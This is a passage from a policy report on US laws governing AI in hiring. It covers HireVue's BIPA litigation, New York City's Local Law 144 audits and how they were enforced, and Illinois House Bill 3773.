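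HireVue's public statements support the explanation that it ended facial analysis because of both low predictive value and public criticism, but they do not show whether the Act contributed. They also lack evidence that could help answer that question. Internal records from the months before March 2020 could show who proposed the change and why. It would also help to know how many Illinois applicants refused consent or complained after the Act took effect, and whether any employers asked HireVue to remove facial analysis.

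### BIPA and the lawsuit against HireVue

Illinois already regulated facial data under the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which covers the collection, possession, disclosure and sale of identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans. People who sue under it can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional one, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*.

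Until recently a person might have claimed that sum for every scan. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* gives the example of a railway worker who alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans, worth up to $7.5 million. An amendment effective 2 August 2024 limits a person to at most one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. On 1 April 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois applied this limit to lawsuits already pending, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. A company that negligently scanned the faces of 10,000 applicants could still owe $10 million.

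The BIPA suit against HireVue began in a Cook County court on 27 January 2022, according to Shaak's *Video Screening Co. HireVue Illegally Collected Illinois Job Applicants’ Facial Scans*. It later moved to federal court as *Deyerler v. HireVue*, with six Illinois residents as plaintiffs. They alleged that HireVue had collected their face geometry during interviews without obtaining the consent or publishing the retention policy that BIPA requires.

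HireVue disputed the facts, and a former senior vice-president stated that most customers did not use the AI assessments and that only one plaintiff, Max Ellithorpe, had taken one. In February 2024, Judge Daniel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered that statement only when deciding whether he had jurisdiction over HireVue, a Utah company. When deciding whether the plaintiffs had a valid claim, he had to assume that their allegations were true, so his opinion made no finding that HireVue had scanned anyone's face.

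The judge let claims proceed over consent, the retention policy and disclosure to data-storage companies. He dismissed the claim that HireVue had unlawfully profited from biometric data, because selling software is not the same as selling the data it collects. He also rejected HireVue's argument that the Act displaced BIPA. He accepted that the two laws appeared to differ on consent, retention and disclosure, but did not think this made them incompatible.

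The plaintiffs later revised their complaint, and the judge again refused to dismiss it. Two months after that ruling, on 20 January 2026, HireVue and the three remaining applicants jointly filed to end the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). Joint dismissals often follow a settlement, but this one does not prove that HireVue paid anything, and no court decided whether the company had broken the law.

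Even so, plaintiffs used BIPA to keep HireVue in court for four years, which nobody has done under the Act. BIPA also gives vendors a financial reason to avoid facial data, which the Act does not. That may have influenced HireVue in 2020, although the company did not say so and the *Deyerler* suit came too late to have been a factor. BIPA is much less useful to applicants who object to how software scores their transcribed words, because a transcript is neither a face scan nor a voiceprint.

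### Complaints about speech and what HireVue analyses now

EPIC warned in January 2021 that HireVue would keep analysing speech and intonation, with similar risks to privacy and fairness. Zuloaga told SHRM at the time that pauses and tone were small factors and that the company was reviewing them for bias. Parker said HireVue mainly assessed the content of answers, not accent or diction.

Accent can still affect a score if software transcribes the answer before scoring it. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) makes this argument on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the financial software company Intuit and speaks with a deaf accent. HR Dive reported that the complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on 19 March 2025.

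D.K. had led a team of tax advisers for three seasons and received bonuses each year. When she applied for promotion in 2024, Intuit required a HireVue interview. According to the ACLU, parts of the audio had no subtitles, and Intuit did not provide the human captioning she requested. She did not get the job and received feedback to "practice active listening". The ACLU alleges that HireVue's software probably mistranscribed her answers and then scored the faulty text. It cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems got half of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers' words wrong on average. The study makes the allegation credible but does not show how accurately HireVue's software transcribed D.K.'s answers.

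A notice like the one the Act requires would have done little for her, because she already knew about the system and had warned Intuit that it might exclude disabled applicants. She feared that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances, so she did not ask. Ajunwa and Rieke had said that this pressure would undermine consent.

In its current customer guide, HireVue states that its AI-scored interviews analyse only the transcribed text of an applicant's answers, not facial expressions, body language, speech patterns or accent. A speech-recognition program produces the transcript, a language model interprets it, and a statistical model scores it on competencies such as problem solving. The scores correlate at 0.69 with those of expert human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. HireVue still analyses how applicants speak in a separate product, AI Interviewer, which can score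 spoken English for fluency and pronunciation.

HireVue puts its average transcription error rate in English below 10%. An average can hide a much higher rate for deaf speakers, and a model that reads only text cannot distinguish a transcription error from a poor answer. HireVue also says in the guide that applicants may decline AI scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers against the same criteria. The Act does not require this alternative. When customers ask whether anyone has independently audited its tools for bias, HireVue still quotes ORCAA's 2020 conclusion, alongside two other audits.

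## What later hiring laws kept and changed

Between 2020 and 2024, Maryland, New York City and Illinois adopted four more measures on software in hiring. Maryland's law and Illinois's 2021 amendment, like the Act, set no penalty for employers that ignore them. New York City's Local Law 144 and Illinois's House Bill 3773 provide for both enforcement and penalties, and Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for researchers and auditors to test whether employers follow it.

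| Measure | Main duty | Enforcer | Cost of a breach | Documented link to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's 2020 law | Signed waiver before facial recognition in an interview | None named | None stated | Not established |
| 2021 amendment | Report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state | None; the commerce department only receives and analyses data | None stated | Amends the Act |
| Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice | New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | $500, then up to $1,500, per violation per day | Not established |
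| House Bill 3773 | No discriminatory use of AI; notice | Illinois Department of Human Rights, Human Rights Commission and courts | Compensation for the person's loss | Andrade backed both |

### Maryland's signed waiver

Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2020, nine months after the Act. It bars employers from using a facial recognition service during a job interview to create a template of the applicant's face (a machine-readable pattern of its features) unless the applicant signs a waiver. The waiver states the applicant's name, the interview date, that the applicant consents, and whether they read the waiver. Maryland is stricter than Illinois on written consent, which the Illinois Senate removed from the Act in 2019. An employer without a signed waiver would find it hard to show that it had complied, but the law does not specify the consequences.

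Maryland's law also covers fewer kinds of software. It doesn't cover programs that score only an applicant's words, and a program that scores facial expressions is covered only if it creates a template. That leaves room for disputes like the one between EPIC and HireVue over the meaning of "facial recognition." The dates of the two laws and their shared focus on interviews make it plausible that Maryland borrowed from Illinois, but only Maryland's committee records or statements from the bill's sponsors could establish that.

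### The 2021 amendment and its empty reports

Andrade sponsored the 2021 amendment with three other Democrats, and it became law on 9 July 2021, according to LegiScan's *IL HB0053*. In his office's press release, *Andrade Expands Protections for Consumers, Heath Care Workers, and Minority Job Applicants*, he said that the state could not let "vague personality tests" put minority applicants at a disadvantage. The amendment added the Act's first provision on the subject of Flowers's 2019 objection.

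The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires an employer that "relies solely" on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it did and did not choose for interviews, and of those it hired. The report is due by 31 December. The commerce department then has until 1 July to tell the governor and legislature whether the data show racial bias in the use of AI.

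No employer sent the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity any data in the first three years, so the department's reports for those years contain no finding on bias. The department was still issuing reports in June 2026, when it published the *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report*.

The word "solely" may explain the silence. An employer using the HireVue process that ORCAA audited could say it did not rely solely on AI because a human reviewed the middle scorers, even though software alone rejected the lowest. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of Local Law 144, found no vendor that appeared to offer fully automated hiring decisions. The amendment may therefore cover no employer in Illinois.

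### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies more broadly than the Illinois act. The council passed it on 10 November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned in December, according to the certificate in the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). The city delayed the start twice and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

New York City requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates. The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). This resembles the Illinois Act's requirement to explain the "general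 types of characteristics", but the city's law covers software that scores résumés or games as well as videos.

New York City did not adopt the Act's consent rule. Candidates may ask for another form of assessment, but employers have to provide one only if another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. Rieke's objection to the Illinois law, that applicants who refuse may lose any chance of the job, therefore applies in New York too. The city's law also allows employers to keep using a tool after an audit finds large differences between groups, if they publish the differences.

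A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets this test, so two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters treat the score as a minor factor.

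The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Each day counts separately. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 for each of 365 days), but adds that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. It also states that job seekers have no private right of action under the law.

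### Whether employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for evidence of compliance on the websites of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and checked its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers by email for anything the search had missed.

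The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply with the law.

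In the published audits, only nine of 386 impact ratios, which compare groups' results much as HireVue's own test did, were below the 0.8 rule of thumb. But auditors told the researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has a reason not to publish, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fine. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

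The study covered the first months of enforcement, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. Little had changed by September 2024, when a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with posted audits, according to Columbia News Service.

A favourable audit may miss adverse impact in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications scored between 2018 and 2022 by Pymetrics, the vendor whose audit Brookings had preferred to HireVue's. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When jobs were analysed separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Local Law 144 lets employers pool their data with those of other employers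 using the same software, and the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and job-level results. The 2021 amendment has a similar weakness because it does not require employers to break down their figures by job.

### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The auditors phoned test complaints in to the city's 311 line, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, DLA Piper reports. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which was published by a consultancy that sells bias audits. The city had received very few complaints, but because most test calls never reached the department,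 that is weak evidence that applicants had nothing to complain about.

The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the city had reviewed. The city had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, including doubts about whether the companies' auditors were independent and whether the companies had posted results properly. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so this check could not have caught an employer that ignored the law altogether.

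The sources disagree on whether the city can investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers, whereas the comptroller's auditors said that it may act before anyone complains. Both may be partly right. An official can read a company's website, but would need more power to make the company reveal how much weight its recruiters give a score.

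The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had identified. DLA Piper expected tougher enforcement after the audit, but the department rejected the changes most likely to uncover employers that have published nothing. In *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

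Adding fines to the Act would therefore probably not have been enough. New York can fine employers only if officials learn of a violation, and officials have struggled to find violations even under a law that makes employers publish their results. The Act doesn't require employers to publish anything, so an inspector would have no website to check. An applicant who never received a notice would not know there was anything to report. BIPA has had more effect on companies because people can sue for fixed sums, which gives their lawyers a reason to look for violations.

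Local Law 144 has produced some public audits and led at least one employer to change its practice, while Illinois's 2021 amendment produced no data in three years. But the two laws apply to different tools, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the fines.

### House Bill 3773

Governor Pritzker signed House Bill 3773 on 9 August 2024, five years after he signed the Act, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026. It adds rules on employers' use of AI to the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general anti-discrimination law. An employer commits a civil-rights violation if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, if it uses ZIP codes as a stand-in for such a group, or if it fails to give notice that it uses AI. The law covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It generally applies to employers with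 at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

House Bill 3773 relies on the Illinois Human Rights Act's existing enforcement scheme. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* describes two routes, an administrative charge and a civil suit in an Illinois circuit court. A person normally begins by filing a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights within two years of the alleged violation. The department investigates, and the person can then take the case to the Illinois Human Rights Commission, a tribunal that hears such complaints, or to a circuit court. Compensation depends on what the person lost, such as pay, and can include legal fees.

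An applicant who consents to AI analysis of a video may lose the job because of a score biased against her ethnic group. If her employer followed the Act, it gives her no remedy. Under House Bill 3773 she can file a charge, and the department's investigators can ask the employer how other groups scored, which she cannot find out herself. This answers much of what Flowers said in 2019. It also matters more since a 2025 federal executive order put liability for adverse impact under scrutiny, as Bommasani and colleagues note. In July 2026 a bill to write that standard into the Human Rights Act more generally was awaiting Pritzker's signature, according to Miletich's *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature*.

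The newer law also defines AI, which the Act does not. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Software trained on interviews with successful employees clearly fits, but a program that only counts words from a list the employer wrote may not, because it arguably infers nothing.

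House Bill 3773 does not require consent, an explanation of how the AI works or deletion of the video. The National Law Review's *Illinois Amends Human Rights Act to Address AI Use in Hiring* (2024) reminded employers that the Act still applies alongside the new law. An employer that gives the new notice but scores a video without consent violates only the Act, which still provides no remedy. An applicant who received no notice can complain under the newer law, but may recover little if the missing notice caused her no harm.

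It is also uncertain how far the notice duty reaches applicants. Seyfarth and the National Law Review say employers must notify both applicants and employees, while the Washington Legal Foundation mentions only employees. Proposed rules would have settled this by including "prospective employees". The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) announced them on 15 May 2026 and invited comments until 29 June.

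Under those rules, employers would have had to give a notice naming the AI product and its vendor, the decision it influences, its purpose, the categories of data it collects and the types of job involved. The notice would also have included a contact and mentioned the right to a reasonable accommodation. The rules listed the analysis of facial expressions or voice in interviews as a covered use. They also treated AI as in use whenever it "influences or facilitates" a decision, so employers could not have avoided the requirements by giving a score little weight, as they can in New York.

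On 2 June the department postponed the rules and the public hearing on them, citing "continued collaboration with other state agencies" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's briefing of 25 August still described the rulemaking as postponed and gave no new date. Employers have therefore had to give notice since January 2026 without state rules on when or how to do it.

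### Evidence of the Act's influence

The Act's influence is easiest to document inside Illinois. Andrade, who was behind the Act, called it a baby step in 2019 and expected more legislation, which he then helped to pass. He was behind the 2021 amendment, which changed the Act's own text, and he backed House Bill 3773 with Representative Abdelnasser Rashid. A press release from the Illinois House Democrats on the bill's passage mentions the 2021 amendment as part of Andrade's earlier work, and they described him as the bill's champion when Pritzker signed it.

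House Bill 3773 may draw more on Andrade's other 2019 bill, which dealt with inferring an applicant's race or neighbourhood, than on the Act. House Bill 3773's ban on using ZIP codes as a proxy addresses the same problem. The Act has no similar provision, so the two laws are connected more by Andrade's career than by their wording.

There is less evidence of the Act's influence outside Illinois. Matt Jedreski, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told TechTarget in 2019 that other states, especially progressive ones, "are looking to Illinois to lead the way on this". His precedent was BIPA, which came before similar laws in Texas and Washington. But in 2022 Kammerer was still urging other states to follow Illinois, and described regulation of AI video interviews as almost non-existent.

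*Null Compliance* traces Local Law 144 to New York City's own long and troubled efforts to open its agencies' algorithms to scrutiny. Those efforts turned to commercial software in early 2020, when Laurie Cumbo sponsored the hiring bill. The Illinois Act had taken effect only weeks before, so it could have influenced the bill. The paper does not rule out a reference to Illinois in the bill's history, and the council's committee reports and hearing testimony would be the best places to look for one.

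By 2026 researchers were treating New York's law, rather than Illinois's, as the starting point for regulating algorithmic hiring. Bommasani and colleagues write that Local Law 144 "set precedent on directly regulating algorithmic hiring", although the Illinois Act had taken effect almost two years before New York's city council passed that law. Their choice is understandable because their paper is about bias in game-based tests, which New York's audits cover and the Illinois Act does not. Their statement doesn't show what legislators had read.

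Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, shows why similar wording is poor evidence of influence. The Washington Legal Foundation says the bill's framework derives from laws such as Local Law 144. But the bill omits that law's bias audit and relies mainly on written notice to applicants and employees, so it looks more like the Illinois Act. Under the bill, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. Flowers predicted in 2019 that employers would blame the software, but the foundation does not connect this provision to her or to Illinois.
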